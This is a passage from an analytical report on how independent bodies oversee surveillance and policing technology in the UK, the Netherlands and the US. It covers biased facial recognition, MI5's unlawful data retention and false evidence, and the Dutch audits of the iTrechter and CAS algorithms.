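The inspectorate reported on 11 November 2026, and its findings weaken the human-checks argument but do not refute it. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the Guardian's account, lists them. Some investigators did not know that a match is only intelligence, and some did not make enough further inquiries before acting on one. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the result and took inappropriate action. Users also uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces, and forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. The algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

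Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the police chiefs, was pleased that the inspectors had recognised the technology's possibilities. Pete Fussey, an academic who used to advise the police on it, pointed out that meaningful human scrutiny is a legal requirement. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch said that police do not log their searches, so people may become suspects without ever finding out why. If that is right, the lack of reported wrongful arrests is even harder to interpret.

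The ICO's newer audits were less favourable than its first. In August 2026 it published results from five forces. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reports inconsistent compliance and a need for significant improvements. Forces did worse on retrospective searches than on live recognition. The ICO wanted better senior oversight and training, clearer records, and checks on accuracy and bias. It found the forces willing to change and made recommendations, although it could have issued orders.

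In March 2026, the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* reported that Essex Police had paused live facial recognition because of accuracy and bias risks. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police pause* reports that evaluations of the Corsight software followed, including a laboratory test of a Corsight algorithm for a national police body that same month. This is the clearest case in Britain of a force suspending a tool because of doubts about its accuracy.

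Accuracy tests can't detect every kind of unfairness. South Wales Police, whose software had done well in 2023 tests, scanned 271 people in officer-initiated checks in 2025, including 14 children, two of them under ten. Ethnic minority people were 24 per cent of those scanned, but about 7 per cent of the population and 11 per cent of those arrested. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) reports the figures, which Big Brother Watch obtained through a freedom of information request. The numbers are small, but the imbalance arises when an officer decides whom to photograph, before the software is used. The force is reviewing its approach.

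### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from the French company Idemia for a national matching service. It chose the algorithm in an open competition, partly on how well the bidders' algorithms performed in its own test environment. The laboratory then tested the chosen algorithm. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that test reports that the algorithm can search accurately at settings where its performance does not vary significantly between demographic groups.

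By November 2026, the Home Office was calling the new algorithm "without bias" in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), although the laboratory's result applied only to particular settings. Cognitec's old tool might have passed part of the same test. At a threshold of 0.85, the laboratory found no statistically significant differences in the tool's false positives, and the tool still found 97 per cent of true matches. The police chose not to keep using this much fairer setting.

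The Home Office intends to recommend settings for the new service based on the laboratory's evidence and to monitor the results. But according to its summary, the police will decide on later changes "as a matter of operational policy". The police raised and then lowered the old threshold in this way within about a month, without the regulator's knowledge. A certificate that fixed the permitted range of thresholds and required approval for any change outside it would close this gap with little added burden.

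The replacement is also late. At the end of 2025, the Home Office expected it to be operational in 2026, but under the November announcement forces can roll it out "from next year". Some forces will therefore have kept using the old tool for more than two years after police chiefs learned of its bias.

### The planned law and regulator

The inspectorate and the campaigners agree that Britain has no comprehensive law on police facial recognition. Big Brother Watch (2026) made the same complaint in its response to the consultation. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, the Home Office accepts the need for such a law and proposes a single independent body to take over and extend existing oversight roles.

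The government also wants any such technology that law enforcement uses to be independently tested for bias by age, sex and race. Police would have to use facial recognition proportionately and on the basis of intelligence, only where they believe wanted people could be present. The crowd calculation suggests that this limit would considerably reduce the share of alerts that are wrong. A statutory code of practice would set the detailed rules.

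The Home Office presents the plan as a way to keep public confidence in a tool that works. It credits fixed live cameras in Croydon, in south London, with 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, and reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5 per cent from the year before. The arrests are a real benefit, but the fall in crime is harder to attribute to the cameras because the announcement does not compare Croydon with other areas. Neither figure measures the performance of the retrospective tool, which was the one known to be biased.

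The new body's powers look modest so far. It would advise on standards, scrutinise the police and make recommendations to ministers. In extreme cases it could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a technology. That is more than the camera commissioner or the inspectorate can do now. But the ICO can already order a force to stop without going to court, and it hasn't used that power against the database tool. The announcement doesn't mention approval before use, or a duty on the Home Office and the police to send bad test results to the regulator.

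Webster welcomed the plan in the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) and listed questions it leaves open, including whether the new body will have the money and expertise for its task and who will judge whether a particular technology works and is acceptable. Under the AI Act, the certifier would make that judgement for police biometrics that need a certificate. The British government has yet to say who will make it, and the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new rules, had not reached Parliament when Webster wrote on 17 November.

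## The United Kingdom: judicial inspectors and MI5's data systems

The Information Commissioner had the power to demand the tests that showed bias in the police face-matching tool, but didn't know they existed. Under a stricter rule, Britain's intelligence services must report their own breaches to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge whose inspectors have security clearance and may examine classified systems. MI5, the domestic security service, still kept intercepted data unlawfully for more than four years before it told the Commissioner in February 2019.

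### The Commissioner's powers and budget

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 created the post of Investigatory Powers Commissioner, and the Commissioner's office, IPCO, opened in 2017. The prime minister appoints the Commissioner for three years, choosing a present or former senior judge whom the Lord Chancellor and the heads of the judiciary have jointly recommended. Except in a few cases such as bankruptcy or imprisonment, the prime minister can't dismiss the Commissioner early unless both Houses of Parliament agree. Other senior judges, the Judicial Commissioners, work under the same terms.

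For the most intrusive powers, such as interception and hacking, a minister issues the warrant and a Judicial Commissioner must approve it before the agency acts, except in urgent cases. A refusal therefore stops the operation, whereas the French commission can only advise. According to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), the judges refused 13 of about 7,200 requests that year. They asked for more information in 93 cases and approved most of those after the applicant supplied it or revised the request.

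IPCO also carried out 393 inspections in 2024, 36 of them at the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence. It oversees about 600 public authorities, which must by law hand over what it needs. After an inspection in November 2023, the Foreign Office refused to show inspectors documents that its own applications had cited, the first such refusal by any public authority. Sir Brian Leveson, who became Commissioner in 2019, sent the next foreign secretary a formal demand, and IPCO received the documents in September 2024.

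The office's budget is less independent than its judges. The home secretary, who issues MI5's warrants, decides what staff and equipment the office needs after consulting the Commissioner, and the Treasury must approve staff numbers. For 2025/26 the office received £15.3 million, about 4 per cent less than the year before, although its work was growing. It had already reduced the number of Judicial Commissioners from 15 to 13 and the days each works from 90 to 80. Leveson warned the government that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections.

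The 2016 Act set up a Technology Advisory Panel to advise the Commissioner on changing technology and on ways to use surveillance powers with less intrusion. The computer scientist Muffy Calder chairs the six-member panel of academics, technical experts and former spies, according to Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers*. In 2024 members joined inspections at MI5, its sister agencies and several police bodies, partly to advise and partly to learn how those organisations work. The panel is too small to test the systems of 600 authorities, so it mainly helps inspectors ask better questions.

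### A system that MI5 did not fully understand

The main source for the MI5 failure is *(1) Liberty, (2) Privacy International* (2023), the public part of a judgment by the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about the intelligence services. The judgment refers to the system only as the "technology environment". MI5 used the system to store and analyse data collected under warrants and other authorisations. Inspectors later examined how staff deleted confidential communications between lawyers and clients. The quantity and most of the details remain secret.

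The law required MI5 to make as few copies of intercepted material as possible, let as few people as possible see it, and destroy every copy once there was no reason to keep it. For bulk interception, a 2016 code added maximum retention periods, normally two years or less, and automatic deletion where possible. MI5 admitted that it had not properly reviewed and deleted data in the technology environment. The Tribunal ruled in a secret judgment on whether MI5 had also broken the rules on copying and access.

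MI5 had its own form of certification for such systems. An accreditor, whose job was to assess risks impartially, gave the environment interim approval in October 2010. The approval limited what the system could hold and noted several high risks, including the lack of any policy on how staff should use and manage the system. MI5 accredited it again in March 2014, with high risks still listed. An internal paper from March 2017 contained both a request that colleagues endorse a formal accreditation and an admission that MI5 could not assure outsiders that it handled information lawfully.

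In a minute of 18 November 2014, staff recorded the central problem, that MI5 kept a vast amount of data it didn't need and did not apply its deletion policy to much of what it held. But their worry was that MI5 might overlook documents it had to disclose in court cases. Sir Martin Donnelly, a former senior civil servant who reviewed the affair for the home secretary in 2019, found that internal reviews had treated the deletion problem as a risk without connecting it to MI5's legal duties. Those reviews also found that MI5 did not understand what data the system held.

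By January 2016 staff were writing about "ungoverned spaces" in the system, and one undated paper compared much of it to the "wild west". MI5 accepts that it should have notified its overseers in 2016. In October 2018 its executive board learned that the system was not handling data in line with the law.

MI5 still delayed telling the Commissioner. On 18 October it told the Home Office that it no longer needed to brief the Commissioner, because it had downgraded the risk from red to amber. A board paper of 30 October suggested briefing the overseers before they found out, but noted that the Commissioner might be unwilling to approve further warrants until MI5 had fixed the problem. In December an internal adviser recommended reporting the problem as soon as possible, and a committee of the board agreed on 24 January 2019. A week later the deputy director general wrote to the Commissioner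 that MI5's work to implement the 2016 Act had gone well and had strengthened its "culture of legal compliance". The Commissioner heard of the problem three weeks after that letter.

### Why earlier inspections missed it

In 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks about mass surveillance, Sir Anthony May, who held one of the posts that preceded the Commissioner's, asked every agency how it stored and deleted intercepted material. MI5 sent him an overview, and his office carried out an inspection. May concluded that some retention periods were far too long, some deletion was inadequate, and the rules across MI5's systems were illogical. But MI5 was starting a long programme to reorganise its information, and he thought it impractical to demand big changes in the meantime.

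His office returned on 26 November 2014, eight days after the minute about the vast amount of unneeded data. Inspectors received a briefing on deletion and concluded that MI5's compliance was good. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal did not think that MI5 had misled the inspectors, because it accepted that MI5 was not yet aware of serious deletion failures across its systems. The inspectors had relied on MI5's description of its systems, which MI5 did not know well enough to describe correctly.

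A sample of warrants could not have revealed the failure either. A warrant file shows whom MI5 wanted to watch, why, and who agreed. Under the 2018 code on hacking, the application also had to include an assurance that MI5 would keep the material no longer than necessary, but an inspector could not tell from the file whether anyone had deleted the data. To find that out, someone has to check whether material that should have been deleted is still on the system, which is difficult if the agency has no reliable list of what the system holds.

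The duty to report errors did not solve the problem. The 2018 code on interception gave an agency ten working days to report an error, but only once the agency's own internal procedures had established that one had occurred. For years MI5 described its situation as a risk of breaking the law. Home Office officials read about this "red" risk in MI5's quarterly reports from December 2016 but never pressed for details. The official responsible later said he had understood it as a possible future failure, not a present one.

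The Tribunal rejected this reasoning and quoted a Canadian judge who had found the same habit in Canada's intelligence service. The judge wrote that once officials call an illegal activity a "high legal risk", they can weigh it against the benefits of an operation, although the law does not permit this. In late 2018, MI5's management board had discussed "accepting more risk", a proposal the Tribunal called extraordinary. A certifier that relies on a police force's risk register could easily be misled in the same way.

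### Special measures

Once the inspectors knew where to look, they confirmed the problem in five days, from 18 to 22 March 2019. On 5 April the Commissioner, Sir Adrian Fulford, decided that MI5 had held and handled data "in an undoubted unlawful manner". He found that ministers had issued warrants, and his own judges had approved them, without knowing the true position. He also thought that MI5's board had understood enough by January 2018 to question whether it could lawfully keep using the system, and called its failure to disclose the seriousness of the problem inexcusable.

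Fulford in effect put MI5 in special measures. If it couldn't show that it would handle new material lawfully, his judges would probably refuse its next warrants. The Tribunal's public account mentions no warrant refused for this reason, but the threat was credible because MI5 depends on warrants for much of its work. The judges therefore had much more power than the Dutch inspectorate, which could only repeat its findings.

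MI5 moved quickly at first. In May it reported possible problems in two parts of a second system, where it had known of some risk since 2016. Inspectors returned three times and by October had concluded that MI5's arrangements for data collected under warrants were adequate, although it had only begun deleting old material. Fulford publicly praised MI5's "speed, focus and dedication". But Mary Calam, who independently checked MI5's improvements, reported in February 2021 that it had missed a June 2020 deadline for bringing all its data into compliance and had still not finished that December.

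MI5's director general expressed profound regret to the home secretary for the delay and said the board had grasped the scale of the problem only in late 2018. Donnelly interviewed officials and found no attempt to hide information. The Tribunal had no evidence of one either, but it considered the board's silence a serious misjudgement.

### The Tribunal's judgment

Two campaign groups, Liberty and Privacy International, took MI5 and the home secretary to the Tribunal, which ruled on 30 January 2023 that MI5 had been in serious breach of its duties since late 2014. Warrants issued from then until 5 April 2019 were unlawful because the required safeguards were not in place. The Tribunal also faulted successive home secretaries for not asking what the reported risk meant. It found that MI5 had broken its duty of candour in an earlier case brought by Privacy International by failing to disclose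 how it used bulk communications data.

The Tribunal refused the claimants' requests to cancel the warrants and order MI5 to destroy the data. The judges reasoned that MI5 had been entitled to collect the material and had kept only a small proportion of it too long. In their view, separating the lawfully held data from the rest would take an enormous search, and destroying everything would harm national security. The Tribunal awarded no compensation because there was no evidence that any individual had suffered harm. The judges considered the Commissioner's intervention to be an effective remedy already, and their own published findings to be part of that remedy.

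Liberty argued that the whole oversight system was inadequate because it depended on MI5 to report itself. The Tribunal answered that Fulford's vigorous action, once MI5 had told him, showed that the safeguards worked. Liberty's *Mass surveillance and Snoopers' Charter* maintains that the safeguards are clearly inadequate if agencies can knowingly breach them undetected for years. The Tribunal is right about the Commissioner's power to correct a known fault, but Liberty has the stronger argument about detection. Neither Fulford's office nor its predecessors had found the failure, and the Tribunal didn't explain how they would have found it if MI5 had stayed silent.

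### False evidence about an agent

In a later case the inspectors did find the truth, but MI5 persuaded them that they were wrong. The case concerned a neo-Nazi informant, known in court as Agent X, whose former partner accused him of abuse. MI5 told the courts in sworn evidence that it had kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying that he worked for it. In fact, its head of communications had told a BBC journalist in June 2020 that he did.

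IPCO's inspectors had looked at the case and concluded that MI5 had departed from the policy. According to IPCO's *Statement from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office*, the office sent MI5 a draft report for fact-checking in February 2023, and MI5 firmly denied the finding. At a meeting that April, IPCO asked for documents to support the denial, and Leveson repeated the request in writing in December. The final report no longer contradicted MI5's false evidence, according to the BBC's *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case*.

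In its later ruling on the false evidence, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal noted that the court learned the evidence was false only because the journalist had kept notes and recordings of the conversations and produced them in late 2024. The inspectors had the right to demand documents, but eight months passed between their spoken request and their written one, and the evidence that settled the matter came from outside the state.

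MI5 then commissioned two inquiries, one internal and one by Sir Jonathan Jones, a former head of the government's legal service. Both concluded that a series of mistakes had produced the false evidence and that nobody had tried to mislead the court, according to the High Court's *Attorney General v BBC and Beth v Investigatory Powers Tribunal press summary* (2025). The judges found serious procedural deficiencies in these inquiries, ordered a new independent investigation and recommended that the Commissioner lead it. The court included the Commissioner among those MI5 had misled, according to the prime minister's statement in Parallel Parliament's *Provision of False Evidence by MI5* (2025).

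The Commissioner was an awkward choice because his office had changed its own report after MI5's denial and would have to examine that episode too. But few other bodies had security-cleared staff, legal powers and knowledge of MI5's files. Leveson gave the work to his deputy, Sir John Goldring. By December 2025 Goldring's team had obtained a great many documents that the courts had not seen, according to IPCO's *Agent X Progress update* (2025).

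Goldring's report came out on 16 July 2026, after the prime minister decided to publish it. He found serious and systemic failures at MI5, which had not properly authorised the departure from its policy (IPCO, *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation*, 2026). The home secretary promised "urgent action" to strengthen oversight (Lawless, *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts about a neo-Nazi informer*, 2026).

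On 3 November the High Court decided that contempt proceedings against MI5 or its officers would not be in the public interest. According to Reuters' *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence* (2026), the judges left the police free to pass evidence of an offence to prosecutors, and MI5's chief apologised again for "serious failures". Green criticised the ruling in *Spies and judges*. MI5 has paid compensation to the informant's former partner, but unless the police act, nobody will face a court for the false evidence.

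### What MI5 reports now

The table gives IPCO's counts of MI5's errors under surveillance law. It covers only part of MI5's work in detail, and some of the categories changed in 2023.

| Year | All MI5 errors | With bulk personal datasets | With interception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 36 | 3 | 11 |
| 2018 | 75 | 1 | 22 |
| 2019 | 130 | 14 | 23 |
| 2020 | 70 | 11 | 25 |
| 2021 | 71 | 11 | 30 |
| 2022 | 136 | 20 | 47 |
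| 2023 | 143 | 43 | 22 |
| 2024 | 203 | 113 | 23 |

The jump in errors in 2024 came entirely from bulk personal datasets, which hold information on large numbers of people, most of them of no interest to MI5. Other errors fell from 100 to 90. MI5 had begun to audit the reasons staff record for searching these datasets, and most of the new errors were typing mistakes. IPCO concluded that none of the 333 errors at the three intelligence agencies that year pointed to a systemic failure, and credited the agencies with a strong culture of reporting.

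A rising error count may well be good news, then, but the early years show that a low count proves little. MI5 recorded only 75 errors in 2018, when its board already knew that a major system was operating unlawfully. Cases in which one error led MI5 to look for others are better evidence. After MI5 found that a covert camera had kept running past the end of its authorisation, it reviewed its other cameras and reported ten more cases.

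Inspectors have begun to ask about equipment as well as warrants. In 2023 IPCO had MI5 and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, check their USB sticks, laptops and tablets. Both were missing a considerable number of devices that might have held material classified up to top secret, though most were encrypted or needed a PIN. IPCO blamed poor tracking, and the agencies have since introduced a register of who has which device and why.

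Another finding from 2023 was that MI5 had arrangements under which companies that were partly telecoms operators voluntarily gave it data about communications. Under the official code, agencies were not to invite such disclosures. MI5 and GCHQ disputed this interpretation, but Leveson ruled against them in 2024 and recorded an error. He also accepted that the rule was close to unworkable, since an agency often can't know in advance whether a company's data fall under it. The government removed the paragraph from the code in June 2025, changing the rules to fit the practice.

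Leveson has had less success with the Home Office. Police forces manage intercepted material on an ageing system that the department runs and had planned to replace in 2020. In July 2024 the department gave up on a central replacement and left forces to build their own. Leveson called the absence of a proper plan unacceptable, but he can't order the Home Office to build a system.

### Oversight of AI

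In 2024, IPCO defined the AI tools of interest to it as those that help officials apply for surveillance powers, carry out surveillance, analyse the results, or decide what to keep and delete, including AI features in ordinary office software. Inspectors now use this definition to identify systems to examine. The Technology Advisory Panel helped write the definition and has produced a framework for judging whether a use of AI is proportionate, which IPCO (2025) published that spring. The annual report for 2024 describes the method but gives no findings about any particular AI system, so the method's value in practice is still unknown.

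The government and IPCO have already disagreed over training data. A 2024 law created a separate regime for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. In its draft code, the government suggested that an agency could take into account what it wanted the data for, such as building and testing machine learning models. IPCO agreed that the purpose matters but pointed out that it could count against the agency, since some models might intrude more on privacy than the raw data do. A Judicial Commissioner will have to decide which way the purpose counts each time an agency seeks approval for such a category of data.

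The same law lets the agencies search datasets that remain with other organisations. IPCO accepts that auditing these searches will often be technically impossible, or undesirable because a log on another organisation's system could reveal whom the agencies are interested in.

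## The Netherlands: the Court of Audit examines police and migration algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) is more independent of the bodies it checks than MI5's inspectors are. Britain's home secretary issues MI5's warrants and also decides what staff the inspectors need. The Court's members serve until they retire, and the government must choose them from a list of three candidates that the House of Representatives draws up. The Court picks its own subjects and reports to parliament, while the Inspectorate of Justice and Security sent its reports on police hacking to the justice minister.

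Most of the Court's influence comes from its yearly audit of the ministries. Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (VI)* (2026) explains that Parliament can't release ministers from responsibility for a year's spending until the Court has approved the state's accounts. The Court also judges how well each ministry is run. If it classes a fault as a "shortcoming" or a "serious shortcoming", it expects the minister to produce a plan that covers causes, deadlines and funding, and it checks progress the following year. It can raise a formal objection if the minister does too little.

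A ministry that ignores the Court's repeated requests for information breaks the law on government accounts. When members of parliament asked how often this happens, the Court replied that it was exceptional (Algemene Rekenkamer, *Beantwoording vragen Tweede Kamer over het Verantwoordingsonderzoek 2025*, 2026). It had recently happened for the first time at the Ministry of General Affairs, the prime minister's department.

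### What the auditors check

In 2021 the Court published a framework for auditing algorithms. It breaks the general duty to use algorithms carefully into risks that auditors can check one by one, under four headings: governance, data and model, privacy, and IT management. An organisation has to define its algorithm's purpose, monitor whether the algorithm achieves it, explain how the algorithm works, test it for discrimination, and control who can access and change the system.

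For each risk, the auditors check what the organisation does to limit it, then rate the remaining risk as low, medium or high. If nobody has tested an algorithm for discrimination, the remaining risk can be high even if the algorithm happens to treat everyone equally. Britain's National Physical Laboratory took roughly the opposite approach when it measured the errors of police face-matching software but did not examine how officers used the results. A certifier under the AI Act would have to check the organisation's safeguards and also measure the software's errors.

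### Nine algorithms in 2022

The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (May 2022) applied the framework to nine algorithms from across the government, and three met all the basic requirements. The Court selected the nine itself, so the result is weak evidence of how many government algorithms would pass, but it shows that an agency could meet the requirements.

The six that fell short included the police's Crime Anticipation System (CAS) and a system used by the migration authorities. CAS divides the map into small squares and predicts where and when crimes such as burglary are more likely, so that commanders can send patrols there. The Court found that the police did not check it for bias. This matters because police records partly reflect where officers have looked for crime, and sending more patrols to the same squares can produce more records there. The effect is probably smaller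 for burglaries, which victims usually report themselves.

The Court's recommendations covered agreements with outside suppliers, IT management, bias, and supervision of algorithms at bodies that work at arm's length from a ministry. The state secretary for digitalisation, who was not responsible for either the police or migration, replied for the government. This suited government-wide recommendations, but it left no minister publicly committed to correcting CAS or the migration system. In 2026 the Court examined a different police algorithm, iTrechter, and its findings on it don't cover whether the police had started checking CAS for bias.

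### How iTrechter selects cars

Cameras along Dutch motorways read the number plate of every passing vehicle. iTrechter (*trechter* is Dutch for "funnel") searches data from these cameras and other sensors for patterns of behaviour, called profiles, that the police associate with crime. When a vehicle fits a profile, the software reports a hit, and officers decide from experience whether to follow it up. They must also observe other suspicious behaviour before they can use their powers.

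Several police teams use the software. The Court examined how one of them, the Flexible Intervention Team, uses it on the main transport routes. It checked 48 risks and concluded that the police controlled most of them well or partly. Several police departments consider whether each profile is lawful and suitable, and a public prosecutor must then approve it before the police use it. The team and the specialists who build the profiles discuss them often and correct mistakes quickly. No profile may run for more than a year.

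But the team does not record what its hits lead to, so the police can't tell how many hits officers followed up, or how many of those stops found anything. The police told the Court that applications like iTrechter are very valuable at a time of growing threats and budget cuts. This may well be true, but neither the police nor the auditors can show it for this team.

The missing records also make discrimination harder to find. The Court distinguishes direct discrimination, in which a profile uses a characteristic such as ethnicity, from indirect discrimination, in which a neutral pattern mainly catches one group. The police justified the characteristics in their profiles with objective information, which reduces the risk of direct discrimination. They had taken no measures against indirect discrimination, according to the Court's longer set of answers to parliament, *Beantwoording vragen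 Tweede Kamer over het Verantwoordingsonderzoek 2025* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2026).

Suppose a profile flags cars that cross the border several times a week and stay for only an hour. It might find drug couriers, but also people visiting relatives, and such visits may be more common in some communities than in others. The police tighten a profile if they notice that it catches an innocent group. But without a count of hits and results, they rely on what individual officers remember of their own stops to notice this.

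The Court found three other main faults. The police had not carried out the data protection impact assessment that the Court considered legally necessary for processing on this scale. They could not fully show that the IT systems behind iTrechter were secure, and only a few people managed access to them. The software was so outdated that in the worst case it could fail beyond repair, and the police had intended for five years to replace it but had not succeeded.

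### What the police changed

The Court published its report on 20 May 2026. A week later, the parliamentary committee on digital affairs sent questions to the justice minister and the Court. The minister's answers, in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), are the fullest public account of what the police would do about the findings.

| What the Court found | What the minister answered in June 2026 |
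|---|---|
| No impact assessment | Not required, because iTrechter is older than the rule; the police will do one for its successor |
| No measures against indirect discrimination | Nobody has checked iTrechter for bias; existing safeguards include approval by a prosecutor and weekly reviews |
| Some profiles don't explain why the police need the personal data | The police are revising the form on which they justify a profile |
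| Procedure leaves out some privacy risks | The police will consider this when they develop the successor |
| Security design impossible to demonstrate | The system is fifteen years old and its design principles can't be reconstructed |
| No record of what hits lead to | Not among the committee's questions, and not in the answers |

In response to the committee's questions, the minister admitted that no one had ever checked iTrechter for discriminatory bias, a fact the Court's report had not stated so plainly. The Court had found the same omission in CAS four years earlier.

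The safeguards the minister listed instead mostly check individual profiles. A prosecutor can see from a profile's description whether it uses a forbidden characteristic, and a test before activation can show whether its thresholds are too low. Neither safeguard can show whether, over a year, officers stopped innocent drivers from one group much more often than those from another.

The Court and the minister disagree about whether iTrechter needed an impact assessment. The minister argued that the duty applies before processing starts, and that iTrechter already existed when the duty took effect on 1 May 2018. I find the Court's view more convincing. The minister's reading may be fair for the software itself, but no profile may run for more than a year, so every profile in use today is newer than the rule, and each one starts a new search of people's data. Europe's AI Act gives older systems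 a similar grace period, so police forces may well make the same argument about AI tools that they keep adding new rules to.

The Court and the minister also describe the privacy problem differently. According to the Court, about half of the profiles it examined did not explicitly explain why the police needed the personal data. The minister said that the auditors had examined three profiles, and that for all three the form required a legitimate purpose but did not ask applicants to explain why their use met it. If both are right, "about half" means one or two profiles out of a very small sample. The police are now changing the form, which is the only change the minister promised for iTrechter itself.

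Most of the other improvements are planned for the Generic Sensing Platform, which will take over iTrechter's functions. It is reasonable for the police not to rebuild software they plan to replace, but they had already spent five years failing to replace it, and the minister gave no dates when the committee asked for a timetable. In the meantime, iTrechter remains in use with its known faults.

The Dutch police could not open the commercial hacking software, but the minister said the auditors in this case had seen the whole IT infrastructure, including security components, without obstruction. The Court similarly attributed the gap in its findings to the software's age, as parts of it were too old for the police to demonstrate that they had applied normal security principles. Even with complete access, a certifier can therefore find that the evidence it needs no longer exists.

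### Why the findings carried little weight

The Court had not classed any of iTrechter's faults as a shortcoming. Because the police are a separate organisation, it covered the system in a chapter on bodies outside central government, and the rules on improvement plans did not apply. The minister's reply dealt with national security strategy, the criminal courts and convictions recorded under the wrong name, and referred readers to an annex for algorithms. In its afterword, the Court pressed the minister again on the criminal courts and the misnamed convictions but didn't mention iTrechter.

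Ministers can respond more quickly when the Court classes a problem as a shortcoming. In 2025 it reported that some final convictions were in the wrong person's name, and it classed the lack of rules for correcting them as a serious shortcoming. Within a year the minister had set out which records officials may change, and the Court lowered its severity rating, though it still didn't know how many people were affected.

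Even this classification has limited force. The Court has published 39 reports since 2012 on problems in the criminal justice system, but cases still take too long. In 2025 the House made its approval of the justice ministry's accounts conditional on improvements, and the minister met only some of the conditions. The Court then considered a formal objection but did not raise one because the House had already asked for a comprehensive plan.

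The justice minister could also have reported progress in the half-yearly police letter of July 2026, but its annex, Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Moties en toezeggingen inzake politie* (2026), mentions neither iTrechter nor the Court's findings. The annex does describe a programme to improve how the police use data, which includes training in law and ethics. The police also intend to make the results of selected projects measurable in the coming years, which is close to what the Court found missing.

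According to the same annex, the police gave up another tool much more quickly. In 2025 the Amsterdam police presented a post that officers could use to choose people at random for checks and searches, partly to prevent ethnic profiling. Critics feared that it would restrict officers' professional judgement and damage the credibility of the police. The House passed two motions about it, and by July 2026 the minister, the police and the local authorities had agreed to stop using the post entirely. The police dropped a device meant to make checks fairer because politicians disliked it, while they continue to use software that nobody has checked for bias. The comparison is not quite fair, since a post is far easier to give up than a national search system.

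### Few audits, long after the start

The Court can't order the police to stop using an algorithm, and nobody needs its permission to start using one. iTrechter had existed for about fifteen years when the auditors published their findings. A problem in a profile could have affected drivers for a year and disappeared when the profile expired, long before any auditor examined it.

The auditors also see very few systems. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025) reports that the Court was examining three algorithms in that year's audit of the accounts, as in previous years, though it could decide to examine more. The organisations concerned knew beforehand that they had been chosen, which gave them time to collect documents and also to tidy up before the audit. The Court also has to divide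 its attention between algorithms and the rest of the state's work. Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verslag van werkzaamheden 2025* lists ten performance audits and two other studies for that year, on subjects including a hydrogen network and the shortage of family doctors.

When it audits the accounts, the Court can connect an algorithm to the policy it serves. In *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2026), the Court asked for improvements to the algorithm that Dutch Customs uses for export controls, and partly for this reason it rated export control policy as a whole as mediocre. A technical certifier could approve the same algorithm as accurate without checking whether the controls around it work.

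The AI Act probably would not require an outside check before a system like iTrechter goes into use. People write its profiles, so the police could argue that it isn't AI in the Act's sense. If it is, it would probably count as a law enforcement tool that involves no biometrics, and the police would assess it themselves as the provider. The Court may remain one of the few outside bodies that examine such tools.

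Checks before use can be slow, as the justice ministry's own approval scheme shows. Ministry staff accredit information systems by confirming that they are secure enough for the sensitive data they hold. In July 2025, only 12 per cent of the systems the ministry had labelled high-risk for security were accredited, according to the Algemene Rekenkamer. The minister blamed a staff shortage and the time it takes to compile files of current documentation. By June 2026, eight of the highest-priority systems were accredited and nine more were under examination.

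The minister has promised not to lower standards to clear the backlog, and has put the most sensitive systems first, which seems the right order. But a public certifier for police AI could face both problems at once. When the AI Act's grace period for older systems ends, some police forces will have to document, for the first time, design choices that developers made many years earlier.

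## The United States: inspectors general and AI at Homeland Security

The Dutch auditors published their findings on iTrechter when the software was about fifteen years old. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has its own inspector general, who has a legal right to its records and could examine a system in its first year. The department includes Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which guards the borders, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country. In January 2026 it listed more than 200 active uses of AI, up nearly 37 per cent from six months earlier, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Since April 2025, a White House rule has required the department to check the riskiest of them itself.

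### An auditor inside the department

An inspector general leads an office of auditors and criminal investigators inside a federal department. In large departments, the president appoints the inspector general with the Senate's consent. The inspector general reports to both the department's head and Congress, so a secretary can't keep an unwelcome finding from the legislators who fund the department. The office can recommend changes but can't order them. The agency agrees or disagrees with each recommendation, and the office keeps it open until the agency shows that it has acted.

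Joseph Cuffari has been the DHS inspector general since 2019. He explained his right to records in a March 2026 letter to Congress, which Senator Peters (2026), the senior Democrat on the homeland security committee, attached to his own letter. The department may refuse him records only if an act of Congress expressly limits an inspector general's access, or if the secretary invokes a special power to protect national security and similar interests. The same power lets the secretary end an audit or investigation. The secretary must then give written reasons, and the inspector general must tell Congress and the president whether he agrees with them. Senator Duckworth (2026) wrote in February that no secretary had ever used this power.

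The department's privacy office and its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties answer to the secretary and are closer to what Sinnar calls internal advisers. The privacy office approves privacy impact assessments, which describe what personal data a system collects and how the agency limits the risks. The civil rights office also investigates complaints from the public.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is outside the department. It audits the executive branch for Congress, and its head serves a single fifteen-year term. That makes it the closest American counterpart to the Dutch Court of Audit, though it too can only make recommendations.

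### Tracking phones before doing the paperwork

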